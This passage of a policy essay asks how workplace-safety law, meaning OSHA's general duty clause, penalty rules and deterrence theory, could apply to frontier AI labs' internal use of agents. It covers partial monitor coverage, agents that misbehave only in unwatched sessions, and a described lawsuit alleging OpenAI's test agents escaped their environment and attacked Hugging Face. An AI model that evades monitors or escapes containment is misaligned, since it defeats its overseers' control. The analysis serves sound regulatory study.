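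The third element is easier to prove than it sounds, because OSHA only has to show that an accident would likely cause death or serious harm, not that an accident is likely to happen.

Only about one or two percent of the violations OSHA cites in a typical year are general duty violations. Nobody seems to keep a regular count of how many are upheld when employers contest them, and most contested cases settle, sometimes on terms as useful to OSHA as Amazon's. A win rate would therefore be a poor measure of what the clause achieves. The decided cases are more useful because they show which elements OSHA has trouble proving.

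### SeaWorld's own records

On February 24, 2010, Dawn Brancheau, a trainer at SeaWorld in Orlando, was lying on a platform just below the water during a show. A killer whale named Tilikum was supposed to copy her by rolling over. Instead he pulled her into the pool, and she drowned. OSHA had no standard for working with killer whales, so it cited SeaWorld under the general duty clause for letting trainers get close to the whales without adequate protection.

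SeaWorld argued that its safety program already controlled the risk. The company trained the whales with food rewards and taught trainers to spot the behavior that usually came before aggression. The D.C. Circuit ruled for OSHA, two to one, relying heavily on SeaWorld's own records. Tilikum had killed a trainer at another park in 1991. SeaWorld didn't let anyone swim with him, and only a team of experienced trainers could work beside him. The court took these precautions as evidence that SeaWorld knew he was dangerous. SeaWorld's incident reports also described whales that attacked without immediate warning signs or ignored trainers' emergency signals.

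Feasibility was easy to prove because SeaWorld had already adopted much of what OSHA wanted. After Brancheau's death, SeaWorld stopped trainers from swimming with any of its whales and kept trainers behind a barrier or at a distance when they worked with Tilikum. OSHA wanted similar protection for trainers working with the other whales. The court also rejected the argument that the trainers had accepted the risk, since the law puts the duty on the employer.

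The SeaWorld case is one of the closer precedents for an AI lab. SeaWorld had trained a powerful animal with rewards, couldn't fully predict what it would do, and relied on staff to notice trouble in time. A lab that runs AI agents under a monitor is in much the same position, though it probably has far more detailed incident records than SeaWorld had.

Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, dissented. He relied on *Pelron*, a 1986 decision about a chemical manufacturer, in which the commission said that OSHA can't treat an industry's normal activities as a recognized hazard, because an employer could then never comply. Kavanaugh thought close contact with whales was part of SeaWorld's show, as tackling is part of football. The Labor Department had said it would not regulate tackling, or speed in stock car racing, and he saw no principled difference. He thought that Congress,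 state legislatures and state courts could decide whether such shows were too dangerous, but that Congress had never given OSHA that authority.

The majority answered that *Pelron* concerned a hazard nobody could prevent without closing the plant, whereas SeaWorld's whales could perform almost the same behaviors with the trainers at a safe distance. It declined to address the football comparison because SeaWorld hadn't raised it before the commission. That left open the hardest question, which is who decides what dangers are essential to a business. If a company can define its product to include the danger, as Kavanaugh would largely have allowed in sports and entertainment, the general duty means little. A lab, for example, could describe its product as research by agents that work too fast for people to check. But giving OSHA that decision would let it redesign the business.

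Federal law has moved towards Kavanaugh's position since 2014. The Supreme Court now requires clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic importance, and in 2024 it ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. A federal AI regulator with only a vaguely worded duty to enforce would probably spend its first years litigating what the duty covered.

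### A death on a roof in Ohio

OSHA lost a case in which the cause of death was just as clear. On August 1, 2012, a 60-year-old temporary worker, identified in the decision as MR, started his first day with A.H. Sturgill Roofing. The foreman gave him the easiest job, pushing old roofing material off the edge of a bank's roof into a dumpster. The temperature was about 72°F when he began and 82°F when he collapsed shortly before noon, and his body temperature had reached 105.4°F. He died three weeks later, and the coroner attributed his death to complications of heat stroke.

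A judge upheld OSHA's citation, but in February 2019 the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission reversed her by two votes to one in *Secretary of Labor v. A.H. Sturgill Roofing, Inc.* The majority held that OSHA had not proved that a hazard existed. OSHA relied on a National Weather Service chart that warns of heat illness after "prolonged exposure or strenuous activity". Conditions had been in the chart's lowest warning category, "caution", for at most two of the crew's five hours. OSHA offered no evidence that two hours was prolonged, and its own expert called MR's work light to moderate. The judge had also misread the chart by adding a full 15 degrees for sunshine to the temperature, when the chart allows adding up to 15 degrees to the heat index.

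The majority refused to infer a hazard on the roof from MR's heat stroke and death. He had congestive heart failure, which the company didn't know about and which disability law largely prevented it from asking about.

OSHA also failed to show that Sturgill should have done more to reduce the danger. It proposed five measures, including a plan to let new workers get used to the heat and a formal schedule of rest breaks, but its lawyers presented them as alternatives, so Sturgill needed to have taken only one. The commission found that the company already gave new workers lighter tasks and let them rest whenever they wanted. OSHA said that Sturgill could have limited MR's time in the heat, but never said by how much.

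Heather MacDougall, the commission's chairman, added in a separate opinion that the charge of "excessive heat" was too vague for an employer to know what it had to do. Cynthia Attwood dissented because she thought OSHA had proved every element of the violation.

The decision didn't end heat cases. Experts quoted in Business Insurance's *OSHA use of general duty clause in citations troubles commissioners* noted that the decision depended on very specific facts. Within days, the commission upheld a general duty citation against an employer after a client with a violent history stabbed one of its workers to death. Postal Times' *OSHA Fails to Prove Feasible, Effective Abatement for Excessive Heat Hazard* describes later cases against the Postal Service in which OSHA did prove that heat was a hazard but couldn't prove a feasible, effective remedy.

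The same pattern is likely with AI. An enforcer could often show that something was dangerous but struggle to name a specific measure that would have made it safer.

### The proposal to exempt inherently risky work

In July 2025 OSHA proposed to write much of Kavanaugh's dissent into its rules. The general duty clause would no longer cover hazards "inherent and inseparable from the core nature" of certain professional activities, although employers would still have to take reasonable precautions that didn't change the activity. OSHA said the change would affect only about 500 employers in arts and entertainment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OSHA Plan Saps Enforcement Power for Dangerous Jobs, States Warn* (2025). *OSHA Key Player in DOL Deregulation Wave* (2025), by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, lists motorsports, animal handling and dangerous journalism among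 the industries the change could shield.

State regulators feared that the exemption would spread. OSHA said that states with their own plans wouldn't have to change anything, but it also asked for comments on that point. Barton Pickelman, who chaired the association of State plans, asked why OSHA wanted comments if it wasn't considering making states weaken their rules. Kentucky's legislature had just limited the state's power to go beyond federal standards, and a state official warned that horse racing and bourbon making could become partly unregulated. Puerto Rico's agency worried about heat and violence in construction and emergency work.

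Lawyers for employers told Bloomberg Government that the proposal would give companies more certainty and stop OSHA from citing them for accidents they couldn't prevent. The second benefit is doubtful because *National Realty* already limits the duty to preventable hazards. OSHA took comments until November 1, 2025, and doesn't appear to have issued a final rule.

If an AI law had a similar exemption, labs could argue that the danger is inseparable from safety testing, because they often have to remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. The exemption would need to distinguish removing safeguards, which may well be essential to the testing, from connecting the test environment to the internet, which usually isn't.

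### A duty to people outside the company

Even without an exemption, the existing general duty clause wouldn't cover most AI hazards, because it protects only a company's own employees. Kavanaugh pointed out in *SeaWorld* that OSHA claims no power to protect spectators from foul balls or hockey pucks. The D.C. Circuit has also held that the clause covers physical workplace conditions, not an employer's policies, and a decision to run an agent with weak monitoring looks more like a policy. An AI version of the duty would therefore need a new statute.

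Congress has already extended the duty to protect people outside the workplace. In 1990 it amended the Clean Air Act to give companies that handle extremely hazardous substances a general duty to identify the hazards of an accidental release, maintain a safe facility and limit the damage if a release happens. The amendment cites OSHA's clause as its model, but the Environmental Protection Agency enforces it, and it protects neighbors as well as workers.

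Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 is broader still. It requires employers to protect people who don't work for them from risks the business creates, "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not practicably have done more. American law puts the equivalent burden on OSHA, and Sturgill won partly because OSHA couldn't meet it.

California nearly adopted a general duty for AI in 2024. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing critical harm. SB 53 has no such duty.

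### A lab that ignores its own framework

Suppose a new law required frontier labs to keep their internal use of AI free from recognized hazards likely to cause serious harm to anyone. One lab states in its safety framework that a monitor must review every session of any agent that can change training code, and that anything less is inadequate. Computing power is short before a deadline, so managers have the monitor review only half the sessions for three weeks. An inspector finds out before anyone has noticed any harm.

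The inspector would first have to define the hazard. "A misaligned agent" would fail for the same reason MacDougall objected to "excessive heat". A better charge would be that an agent with permission to change training code was running in sessions nobody reviewed. The inspector would also have to show a significant risk, not a mere possibility of harm. Lab logs showing that similar agents had bypassed controls many times would probably be enough. A lab with a clean record would be harder to charge, and there is no equivalent of the weather service's chart for judging how much risk is significant.

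Recognition would be the easiest element to prove, because the company wrote in its own framework that this level of monitoring is inadequate. The lab might reply that it wrote the framework to be extra cautious, much as SeaWorld said that its precautions made the whales safe to work with. But unlike SeaWorld, which had mostly followed its protocols, this lab broke its own. Messages in which managers discussed the shortfall would also show that they knew about the condition, which OSHA has to prove separately.

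The statute would determine whether the harm was serious enough. An agent that corrupts training code might ruin months of research without physically hurting anyone. If the law counted only deaths and injuries, the inspector would have to trace a chain of events from the altered code to a casualty. It would be simpler for the law to also count serious damage to other people's computer systems and the loss of a developer's control over a highly capable model.

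Abatement would be the hardest element. The inspector would have to name a specific measure and prove that the lab could take it and that it would materially reduce the hazard.

| Measure | Could the lab do it? | Would it reduce the hazard? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the agent until the monitor can review every session | Yes, immediately | Yes, but the lab would say it ends the work |
| Review every session | Yes, if it moves computing power from other work | Only if the monitor is good at catching problems |
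| Remove the agent's permission to change training code | Usually | Probably, unless the agent finds a way around the restriction |
| Have a person approve each change | Only if changes are infrequent | Only if the person reads them carefully |

Reviewing every session is the obvious remedy, since the lab's own framework calls for it. Suppose the agent runs 10,000 sessions a day and tries something forbidden in one of every thousand, or ten times a day. If the monitor catches 80 percent of the attempts in the sessions it reviews, reviewing half the sessions catches four attempts and misses six. Reviewing all of them would catch eight and miss two, which is surely a material improvement because it cuts the number of missed attempts by two-thirds.

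The calculation needs a reliable catch rate, which inspectors could get only from planted tests. It also assumes that the agent behaves the same way whether or not the monitor is watching. If the agent could tell which sessions the monitor reviewed and misbehaved only in the others, the benefit of full coverage would be harder to predict. A lab's lawyers would exploit that uncertainty. The British approach would help because the lab would have to prove that it couldn't practicably have done more, and it knows far more about its monitor than any inspector does.

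The inspector should also not offer the four measures as alternatives, which was OSHA's mistake in *Sturgill*. The lab could then defeat the citation by showing that it had taken any one of them, even if that measure achieved little.

Finally, the lab might say that it told the agent not to touch anything outside its task, and that the agent disobeyed. *National Realty* gives employers some protection when workers break the rules. But an agent is closer to SeaWorld's whale than to a disobedient foreman, because the lab trained it and decides what it can reach. An instruction is also a weak safeguard because agents sometimes ignore instructions, which is the reason for having a monitor.

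### Would labs write vaguer frameworks?

If regulators can use a lab's framework to prove that the lab recognized a hazard, its lawyers have a reason to remove anything precise from it. A requirement that a monitor review every session would become a promise of "appropriate monitoring". The lab would then be harder to charge, and its engineers would have less guidance.

Workplace law can also discourage precautions by treating them as evidence that an employer recognized a hazard. In a case that reached the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (1980), a manufacturer called Armstrong had followed a safety suggestion to install a spring-loaded switch on a paper machine. The switch later broke, and there was an accident. The judge treated the decision to install it as proof that Armstrong had recognized the hazard. An employer who had ignored the suggestion might have been in a slightly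 better legal position. The commission has generally, and sensibly, wanted other evidence as well before it treats a precaution as an admission.

SB 53 already gives developers some incentive to write vague frameworks, because it punishes them for breaking their own. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex centered on ambiguous wording, and the ambiguity helped OpenAI. A general duty would extend this incentive to internal risk assessments and emails, since those could also be used as evidence. But it would also make vagueness less useful, because a lab that deleted every precise commitment could still be liable for hazards the rest of the industry recognized, and its competitors' frameworks would be evidence of those hazards. Vagueness would protect a lab only if all the labs became vague together, which five companies could do more easily than five thousand.

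A law could reduce the incentive further by setting minimum contents for frameworks, such as a number for how much of an agent's activity the monitor must cover. It could also protect companies that find their own faults. Since 2000, OSHA's policy has been not to routinely request employers' voluntary safety audits, and not to cite a violation that an employer found and fixed before an inspection or accident if the employer also took steps to prevent a recurrence. Under a similar policy, the lab in the example would have been protected if it had noticed the monitoring gap and closed it, but not if its managers had chosen to leave it open.

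### California's suit against OpenAI

No court has yet applied a general duty to AI use inside a lab. The nearest test is the suit California filed on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face. The cover page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two old and very broad laws. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public officials act against a public nuisance, roughly, something that unreasonably interferes with a community's health, safety or property.

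The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws, and missed weeks of signs that its agents had escaped it. OpenAI allegedly learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The state also says that OpenAI broke its internal policies while assuring the public that it tested models securely.

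Much of California's case against OpenAI resembles a general duty case. To show that the attack was foreseeable, the state points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings, which were useful to the public, are now evidence against the company. To show that precautions were feasible, the state could point to what OpenAI did afterwards. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) quotes the company's August statement that it was creating more isolated test environments and restricting internet access. SeaWorld's changes after Brancheau's death similarly helped OSHA show feasibility.

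OpenAI's main reply is that the state has singled it out for a challenge every major lab has identified. It also told Boone that it has since created a framework for recognizing when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals, and that it will keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide standards. Under OSHA's test, the main reply would hurt OpenAI on recognition, because a hazard that every lab has identified is one the industry recognizes. It would help on feasibility if no lab had found a way to control the hazard. But keeping test agents off the internet seems feasible, and OpenAI's statement suggests that the company agrees.

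The nuisance claim faces two difficulties. First, a nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the direct harm at Hugging Face was limited. Xinhua reports that the attackers reached five customer datasets. The state answers that OpenAI's testing threatens any computer connected to the internet, and it lists other intrusions, including one into a foreign government's health data. Second, the state will need to show that the danger continues, because a judge can't abate one that has already stopped. The more convincing OpenAI's new safeguards are, the weaker this claim becomes, which may be good for the public even if the state loses.

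Courts have ruled both ways on public nuisance claims. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order that made three companies pay to remove lead paint from older houses, because they had promoted it for indoor use knowing it was dangerous. They settled for $305 million in 2019, after 19 years of litigation. But in 2021 a California trial judge rejected a nuisance claim against opioid manufacturers, and Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment because it thought nuisance law didn't fit the sale of a lawful product. California's case against OpenAI fits the traditional law better than those cases did, since it concerns what the company does on its own systems and how that affects other people. The Florida Attorney General also calls OpenAI a public nuisance in a June 2026 suit, but that suit is about ChatGPT, a product the company sells.

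The claim that OpenAI misled the public may be easier to win. The state would need to show that OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were likely to deceive people, and it could compare those statements with the company's internal records. But if a court ordered OpenAI to stop deceiving people, the company could comply by promising less. Only a win on the nuisance or unfair practices claim would directly require safer testing.

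California wants restitution, civil penalties, the surrender of profits, and an order that OpenAI abate the nuisance. An order that only required OpenAI to test its models safely would be hard to obey or enforce. The state will eventually have to list specific measures and defend them, as OSHA does when it proposes abatement.

SB 53 isn't among the laws on the complaint's cover page, and neither Xinhua nor Lecher mentions it in describing the case. The state could still use it, because the ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state rely on violations of other statutes. But there are good reasons not to build the case on SB 53, which sets a very high threshold for catastrophic risk and provides for civil penalties without giving a judge express power to order safer practices. California's first major case about the conduct of AI agents inside a lab relies mainly on laws that don't mention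 AI.

### Fair notice, and rules that go out of date

The strongest objection to general duties is that companies learn what the law required only after they have broken it. SeaWorld made this argument, and so did MacDougall in *Sturgill*. The objection is stronger against California's Unfair Competition Law, because the state's courts still disagree about how to judge whether a practice is unfair to consumers. A general duty can also let an agency do what legislators refused to do. Congress struck down OSHA's ergonomics standard in 2001, and two decades later OSHA cited Amazon for ergonomic hazards under the general duty clause.

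Courts have tried to make OSHA's general duty clause fairer without getting rid of it. They apply it only to preventable hazards, and some ask whether a reasonably prudent employer in the industry would have known that the proposed remedy was necessary. OSHA also can't introduce a new theory against an employer after the hearing. The court in *National Realty* made this point, and a later appeals court repeated it in *Brennan v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*. SeaWorld lost its fair-notice argument because it had already used the same precautions after earlier incidents.

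The comparison with a prudent employer works less well for AI. With about five frontier labs racing each other, the industry's normal practice may be careless, and a lab could defend itself by showing that the others were just as careless. OSHA's clause avoids part of this problem by counting what the employer itself knew, and an AI law should do the same.

Specific rules tell companies more clearly what they must do, but they go out of date. For many chemicals, OSHA still enforces exposure limits that it adopted in 1971 from lists drawn up in the 1960s. Dangerous models may fall below SB 53's computing threshold as developers learn to train more capable models with fewer operations. Someone writing a rule in early 2025 on how to monitor agents would probably not have anticipated hundreds of them cooperating in an attack. A company that follows an outdated rule has still obeyed the law.

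A general duty and specific rules work better together. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit held that an employer who knows that a standard is inadequate to protect its workers still has a general duty to protect them. Under the same principle, an AI lab could normally rely on its compliance with a specific rule, such as one requiring it to log every agent's actions, but not once its own staff found that agents could alter the logs.

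An AI law could also give companies notice before punishing them. In 1970 a House committee defended OSHA's general duty partly because breaking it would bring no automatic penalty. A regulator could likewise begin with an order naming the hazard and the remedy, publish it without the confidential details to warn other labs, and fine only those that ignored it. Each lab would then get one unpunished mistake for every new kind of hazard, which is too generous when the mistake could be catastrophic. The law could allow an immediate fine where the lab's own records showed that it knew about the danger and carried on anyway, as with the managers who halved their monitoring to meet a deadline.

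## Are OSHA's penalties too low to deter, and what would deter an AI lab?

Managers who cut monitoring to meet a deadline will weigh any fine against what the deadline is worth. OSHA's fines are usually small by comparison, even for a small factory. OSHA states in its manual that it doesn't intend penalties as punishment, but that Congress wanted them large enough to deter. They probably aren't large enough to deter most employers by themselves. They would be trivial for a frontier lab, as would the maximum fine for a single violation under either of the state AI laws.

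Gilmore (2026), in *2026 OSHA Civil Penalties Update*, gives the current range for each type of violation.

| Violation | Minimum | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious (death or serious harm could well result) | $1,085 | $16,550 |
| Other than serious | $0 | $16,550 |
| Repeat | $4,256 | $165,514 |
| Willful | $11,823 | $165,514 |
| Failure to fix a cited hazard | None | $16,550 a day, usually for no more than 30 days |

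These are the 2025 amounts. According to the trade magazine ISHN (2026), a 2015 law raised the maximums to $12,471 and $124,709 and tied later increases to the consumer price index for the previous October. No one could compile the October 2025 index because of the government shutdown, and the law provides no substitute, so the maximums did not rise in 2026. With inflation at about 3 percent, the maximum fine for a serious violation would have risen by roughly $500. The missing index could also complicate the January 2027 increase, because each increase is based on the change in the index from one October to the next.

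Most fines are far below the maximum. In fiscal 2025 the average fine for a serious violation was $4,678 under federal OSHA and $2,720 under State plans, according to the AFL-CIO figures in EHS Today. Where a worker had died, the median fine was $16,550 under federal OSHA, which is the maximum for one serious violation, and $10,550 under State plans. The federal average for serious violations has risen about 5 percent from $4,460 four years earlier, while prices have risen by roughly a fifth.

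OSHA can fine an employer much more when it finds many violations or classifies them as willful. In November 2025 it proposed more than $1 million in fines against a New Jersey vegetable processor after a machine killed a worker who was cleaning it, according to the Department of Labor (2026). But OSHA issued 42 percent fewer willful citations from April to September 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to the senators' letter that Deffebach and colleagues describe. Inspections fell by 20 percent, so willful citations per inspection fell by about 28 percent. Since the fine for a willful violation can be ten times the fine for a serious one, this decline may matter more than any change to the official amounts.

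### From $7,093 to $1,085

OSHA bases the starting fine on the gravity of the violation, meaning how badly it could hurt someone and how likely that is. For a serious violation, the starting fine ranges from $7,093 to $16,550. OSHA then applies separate percentage reductions for having a clean history, acting in good faith, fixing the hazard quickly, and being a small employer.

OSHA applies each percentage reduction to what is left after the one before. For an employer who qualifies for all of them, the lowest starting fine of $7,093 falls to $5,674 after a 20 percent reduction for history, then to $4,256 after 25 percent for good faith. Fixing the hazard quickly takes off 15 percent, leaving $3,617. A firm with 25 or fewer employees then gets 70 percent off, which brings the fine to $1,085, the official minimum.

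Some of those reductions date from July 14, 2025. Before then, only firms with ten or fewer employees got a 70 percent reduction for size, and the reduction for a clean history was 10 percent. The new policy also gives the history reduction to employers that no one has ever inspected. OSHA's earlier manual already offered the 15 percent reduction for quick fixes to employers who corrected a hazard within 24 hours, although the Department of Labor (2025) described it as new. Carrillo, a lawyer at the employment firm Littler, explains that employers now have five days.

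Suppose OSHA cites a roofing company with 20 employees for a hazard with a starting fine of $11,823. OSHA has never inspected the company before. The company has no written safety programme, so it gets no reduction for good faith. Under the old policy it would have paid $4,729. Now it pays $2,838, or $2,412 if it fixes the hazard within five days.

Keith Sonderling, the deputy secretary of labor, argued that small employers trying in good faith to follow complicated laws should not face the same penalties as large ones with abundant resources. The department also expects small firms to use the savings to fix hazards. The argument has some merit, since a $10,000 fine can be a month's profit for a small contractor. But small employers already got large reductions, and the policy doesn't make them spend the savings on safety.

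The reduction for firms never inspected is harder to defend. Environmental Health News' *Trump administration weakens OSHA penalties and inspections, raising risks for U.S. workers* reports experts' concern that the reduction will reward companies whose hazards nobody has found. The average workplace waits 191 years for an inspection, so never having been inspected is normal and is not evidence that a firm is safe. The fiscal 2025 average of $4,678 mostly reflects penalties issued before the change, so the 2026 average may well be lower.

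A frontier lab would get no reduction for size, because OSHA gives none to companies with more than 250 employees, according to TRSA's *Updated OSHA Penalties and Debt Collection Procedures* (2025), a trade association's summary. A lab with a clean history would be fined $13,240 for one serious violation of the highest gravity.

Settlement can reduce a fine further. Contesting a citation postpones repairs, so OSHA's local directors often offer a lower fine or a less serious classification to an employer who will fix the hazard promptly. The classification can matter more to the employer than the fine, because a citation upheld as willful will hurt it in the next case and in any lawsuit. These settlements are often good for workers, but they also mean that an employer with lawyers who can sustain a long contest, as every frontier lab has, can expect to pay less than one without them.

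### Six months for a death

An employer commits a crime under the OSH Act if it willfully violates a standard, rule, order or regulation and the violation kills an employee. The maximum prison term for a first conviction is six months. OSHA's *Penalties*, the text of that part of the Act, still lists a maximum fine of $10,000, but a later federal sentencing law raised the limit to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for a company.

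A willful violation that leaves a worker paralyzed is not a crime under this provision. A breach of the general duty clause that causes a death isn't one either, because the provision doesn't mention that clause. No standard covered killer whales, so prosecutors could not have used the provision over Dawn Brancheau's death at SeaWorld, however strong the evidence. A similar law for AI would miss most new dangers because no standard would cover them.

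The AFL-CIO counts 144 criminal prosecutions over workers' deaths under the Act since 1970, between two and three a year. In 2024, 5,070 workers died of traumatic injuries. Most of those deaths probably didn't involve a willful violation, but a prosecutor also has little reason to spend a year on a case that can end in six months in jail. The AFL-CIO says the current administration has made no criminal referrals.

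Environmental law shows what a government can do with stronger offenses. According to ASSP, the Environmental Protection Agency opened 199 criminal cases in 2023, and 74 percent of the cases charged had an individual defendant. All of those prosecutions ended in conviction, though prosecutors who choose their cases carefully can expect to win most of them.

### Twenty-four dollars a year

The usual economic account of deterrence comes from Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if *p* × *F* > *G*, where *p* is the chance of being caught, *F* is the fine, and *G* is what the company would gain by breaking the rule.

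The average workplace under federal OSHA has a one in 191 chance of being inspected in any year. The average fine for a serious violation is $4,678, so the expected fine for a workplace with one such violation is about $24 a year. A $500 machine guard that lasted ten years would cost $50 a year, and an owner who considered only OSHA fines would not install it. For fines alone to justify a safeguard that cost $1,000 a year, the fine would have to be $191,000, which is more than the maximum for a willful violation.

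The expected annual fine per violation depends on how often OSHA visits. OSHA's plan for fiscal 2026 would stretch the interval between visits to 277 years, reducing the expected fine to $17. For a roofing contractor that OSHA visits every five years, it is about $936. A serious accident or a worker's complaint makes a visit much more likely for any employer, and inspectors often find several violations at once. Even so, an employer in an industry that draws few inspections has little to fear from fines.

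Yet most employers follow most of the rules, as Weil found, partly because injuries cost them money anyway. The theory therefore describes the average employer poorly. It is more useful for judging what happens when a rule is expensive to follow and breaking it harms someone other than the employer, which is the usual position of an AI lab.

### A lab with $50 million to gain

Suppose a lab can save $50 million by skipping a safeguard on its internal agents, because doing so frees computing power and lets the lab finish a model sooner. If the government has a one-in-five chance of finding out, the fine must exceed $250 million for the lab to lose money on average, since a fifth of $250 million is $50 million.

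Both numbers are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $500 million. If a lab believed a few weeks' lead would decide which company dominated the industry, it might put the gain in the billions, and no realistic fine would deter it. But bad publicity and departing researchers would also hurt the lab, so a fine somewhat under $250 million might be enough.

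Better detection reduces the fine needed to deter a lab. If resident inspectors raised the chance of catching the lab from one in five to four in five, a fine of just over $62.5 million would be enough. Ten inspectors at one lab would cost about $10 million a year by the earlier estimate. A legislature that dislikes enormous fines therefore has a good reason to pay for inspectors, since it would need such fines without them.

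### What counts as one violation?

California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The version that New York's legislature first passed set these maximums at $10 million and $30 million. California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state is using against OpenAI, allows $2,500.

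None of these would deter the imaginary lab if a court found only one violation. But the amounts are per violation, and a court may be able to count the violations in a single lapse in several ways. The lab in the earlier example left half of its agent's sessions unreviewed for three weeks. At 10,000 sessions a day, that is 105,000 unreviewed sessions.

| Law | One decision | 21 days | 105,000 sessions |
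| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $21 million | $105 billion |
| RAISE Act | $1 million | $61 million | $315 billion |
| Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 | $52,500 | $262.5 million |

(The New York figures assume that every violation after the first in the same case counts as a later one, which a court might not accept.)

Only the last column contains fines above $250 million, and two of the three are absurd. No judge would order a company to pay $105 billion for three weeks of thin monitoring, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines would prevent it. Still, the size of the fine depends far more on how violations are counted than on which law applies. Nolan reported that OpenAI could face millions of dollars in fines if the Midas Project's accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex proved correct, which assumes that a court would find more than one violation of SB 53. The act doesn't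 define what counts as one violation.

Courts have more experience with the Unfair Competition Law. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, under that law and a companion law on false advertising. The penalty was $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 deceptive communications, such as brochures. The total was high despite the low maximum per violation because there were so many communications.

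The same arithmetic applies to the suit against OpenAI. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, according to Xinhua. If a violation were one of the 80 or so incidents in which OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents, the total would be about $400,000. Counting each of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would give $3.5 million. If the state proved that OpenAI had misled the public, and the court counted one violation for each of a million people who saw the statements, the maximum would be $5 billion. A judge must also consider how serious the misconduct was and what the defendant can afford, so the real figure would be much lower. Even so, the law creates a strange incentive, because the state could probably collect more for what OpenAI told people about its safeguards than for running agents without them.

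The EU AI Act avoids the counting problem. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with more than about $8.3 billion in revenue, one fine could exceed $250 million. The Commission can impose the same fine on a provider that refuses to hand over information or give access to a model for evaluation. It may not be able to impose these fines over a model that never leaves the lab, because it remains unsettled whether the Act covers internal use.

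### How OSHA multiplies small fines

OSHA can get around low maximum penalties by citing each instance of a violation separately. A 1990 directive reserved this method for the worst willful cases, and OSHA used it fewer than twenty times a year, according to the business-funded Washington Legal Foundation (2023). In January 2023 OSHA extended it to some serious violations, such as missing fall protection. OSHA's current policy, *Instance-by-Instance Citation Policy for Serious, Repeat, and Other-Than-Serious Violations* (2024), covers serious and repeat violations of any standard.

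Local officials may cite each instance of a violation separately when they think it necessary to deter an employer and the case has an aggravating feature such as a death, a history of willful violations, or widespread gaps in the injury records. The wording of the standard also has to allow it. OSHA can cite ten unguarded machines ten times under a rule that requires a guard on each machine, and it can count every untrained employee under a rule on training. But if one action would fix every instance, such as installing a single guardrail to protect a whole crew, OSHA counts one violation, however many people could have fallen.

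The limit is tighter under the general duty clause because a federal appeals court ruled in *Reich v. Arcadian Corp.* (1997) that OSHA can cite an employer for each hazard, but not for each worker exposed to it. After an explosion at a fertilizer plant, OSHA had cited the company 87 times, once for each worker in danger, and proposed $4.35 million in penalties, but the court allowed only one violation.

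Under the same rules, the lab that halved its monitoring would probably have committed a single violation, since one change to its settings would have restored the monitor for every session. That puts it in the column of the table with the lowest penalties. The problem is worse with AI agents than in a factory, because a lab controls thousands of agents through the same software, and one fix will often cover them all.

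In 2009, four years after the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, OSHA found that BP had not made many of the repairs it had agreed to. OSHA proposed $87.4 million in fines, the largest in its history at the time, by citing 439 willful violations at $70,000 each and 270 failures to fix earlier violations at $210,000 each. The proposed fines were about half of one percent of BP's 2009 profit. BP eventually settled for about $63.6 million. The 2010 part of the settlement also committed BP to spend at least $500 million on the refinery, which probably did more for its workers than the fines.

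California wants to write similar methods into its rules. A 2021 state law, SB 606, created two new classes of violation for Cal/OSHA. A violation is enterprise-wide when a company with more than one site has a written policy that breaks a safety rule, or shows a pattern of the same violation across its sites, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Enterprise-Wide and Egregious Violations Rulemaking Advisory Meetings* (2025). An egregious violation is a willful one with an aggravating circumstance listed in the law, such as clear bad faith or a large number of injuries.

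Under a draft from early 2025, Cal/OSHA would multiply the fine for an egregious violation by the number of instances in which an employee was exposed to it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The proposal now in formal rulemaking uses specific counts to define an egregious violation and multiplies enterprise-wide fines by the number of worksites. Occupational Health & Safety's *Top Things to Know About Cal/OSHA’s Proposed “Egregious” and “Enterprise-Wide” Violation Regulations* (2026) criticizes the proposal for leaving important terms undefined and not explaining how an employer could rebut the charge. Five years after the law passed, Cal/OSHA still has no final rules for calculating these fines.

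The idea behind enterprise-wide violations suits an AI lab, because the lab's most dangerous mistakes are likely to be policies. But a lab may run everything from one office and a few data centers, so it would make more sense to multiply the penalty by the number of models or projects the policy affected than by the number of worksites.

Fines for a continuing lapse are best counted by the day. The fine then grows until the lab fixes the problem, and nobody has to argue about whether two agents sharing a task committed one violation or two. But the maximum would need to be far higher than SB 53's. A fine of $250 million over three weeks would require a maximum of about $12 million a day.

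### Fines based on revenue or computing power

A fine based on revenue would grow with the company, so legislators wouldn't have to keep raising it. Companies would also have much less to dispute in court than with a fine based on the number of violations. But a lab's internal models have no customers, so a company that raised billions from investors and kept its best model to itself might have almost no revenue. Three percent of that revenue wouldn't deter it. The EU's fixed alternative of €15 million therefore matters, but it is still far below $250 million. SB 53 has a larger gap because its fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

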